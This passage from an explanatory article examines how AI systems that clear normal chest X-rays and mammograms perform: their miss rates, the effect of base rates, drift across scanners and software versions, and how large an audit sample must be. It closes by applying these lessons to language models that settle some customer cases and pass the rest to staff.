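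ChestLink did somewhat better in a study covered by AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. ChestLink reported 9,821 X-rays as normal, of which 15 were clinically significant misses, about one in 650.

It is easy to overstate how much work such a gate removes. In a study summarised in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the AI cleared 28% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of all X-rays, because most of the patients had something abnormal. It made one critical miss, on an X-ray that the original radiologist had also reported as normal.

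A later study of 1,961 X-rays compared several thresholds. According to RSNA, the AI cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays while flagging at least 98% of the others. At the 98% setting, it missed some critical findings that it caught at 99% and 99.9%. It had a lower rate of critical misses than the radiologists' reports, but its mistakes were more serious on average, so an AI with the same error rate as a radiologist can still do more harm. The lead researcher, Plesner, thinks the AI's mistakes were more serious because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the AI doesn't.

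### The same error rate from very different gates

Very large studies report miss rates of about one in a thousand, which sounds reassuring. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and gave the underlying counts. The percentages below come from those counts for the three largest:

| | Moscow, preventive check-ups | United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | India, several sites |
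|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 575,549 | 1,309,443 | 1,012,851 |
| Share abnormal | 45% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Share the AI called normal | 54.8% | 71.5% | 99.8% |
| Error rate among those called normal | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Share of abnormal X-rays missed | 0.1% | 3.8% | 33% |

The error rates among cleared X-rays are almost identical, but the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Its error rate is low mainly because so few people in that group had abnormal X-rays. Calling every X-ray normal would have given an error rate of only 0.3%. When few people are ill, an operator who looks only at errors among the cleared cases can therefore overestimate how well the system separates normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

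The Moscow figures look too good. They count only clinically significant misses, and they include no false alarms among 260,058 flagged X-rays, which suggests that the study treated every flagged X-ray as abnormal. Vasilev says in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* that the developers tuned the three products for maximum sensitivity. The rules would still have to change before Moscow could use the products without radiologists.

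### What made these gates workable

The task is narrow. The AI answers one question about one kind of image, and usually only its "normal" answers have to be reliable for the gate to work. But Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

Radiology also has unusually good records of who turned out to be ill, so it can identify its past mistakes more reliably than most businesses can. Transpara's developer used more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 cancers with biopsy results. The MASAI team could check a cancer registry for two years after screening to find cancers that everyone had missed.

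Finally, researchers or the vendor tested the scores on patients like those they would be used on. Before MASAI began, researchers had studied how cancers were distributed across Transpara's scores in other screening programmes. Oxipit starts each ChestLink installation by running the software on the hospital's own past X-rays, sometimes several years' worth, to estimate what share it can clear with high certainty. The company says this share is 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

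### New patients, scanners and software

A fixed threshold can miss more cancers on new scans even when the score still ranks scans well. Leibig and colleagues set one threshold for their AI working alone so that it would find 86% of cancers, the same as radiologists. It found 84.2% on new scans from the same six sites and 84.6% at two new sites. AUROC didn't fall, going from 0.943 to 0.944 at the same sites and 0.951 at the new ones. Recalibrating on local cases can fix this kind of fault. The decision-referral version did better, with no significant loss of sensitivity at any of the eight sites or with any of the three makes of scanner.

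MASAI had a similar shift. Transpara's scale should have given about 10% of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% of the Swedish scans got that score, so fewer women than expected had a second reader. For the extra-high flag, the team instead set the threshold using scores from the local screening population. The flag was meant to mark the top 1% of scans and marked 1.2%.

Software updates can also change which cases a gate lets through. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, updating from version 1.7 to 2.1 raised the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%. With a gate like MASAI's, the update would halve the number of these cancers that get only one reader. But the share of interval cancers with a score of 10 stayed at about 45%, so the new version was no better on the cancers that radiologists miss.

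Once radiologists stop reading the scans that the AI clears, a hospital may not notice if the AI gets worse. Nash and colleagues warn that the usual audits, which look for disagreements between readers, are no longer possible, and suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the cleared X-rays. That sample would have to be large. If radiologists re-read 5% of the 12,422 X-rays that the AI cleared in the NHS trial, they would expect to find one or two significant misses, or about three if the miss rate had doubled, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 3,600 re-readings, more than a quarter of the X-rays cleared at all five sites in a year.

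### Language models that pass cases to staff

None of these studies involves a language model that settles some customer requests or insurance claims and passes the rest to staff, so none measures the error rate on the cases such a model keeps. The share of cases that never reach staff measures only coverage. Complaints are also a poor guide to errors, because a customer with a valid claim may give up after a refusal, and one who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. τ-bench simulates this kind of work at an airline desk, and most agents' confidence there was little or no help in finding their failures.

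A company could run the same kind of silent trial as the NHS hospitals. Staff would handle every case as usual while the model recorded what it would have decided and which cases it would have escalated. Experts would then review the cases it would not have escalated. They would need to review about 1,200 of those cases and find no serious errors to be 95% confident that such errors were rarer than one in 400, the rate in the NHS trial.
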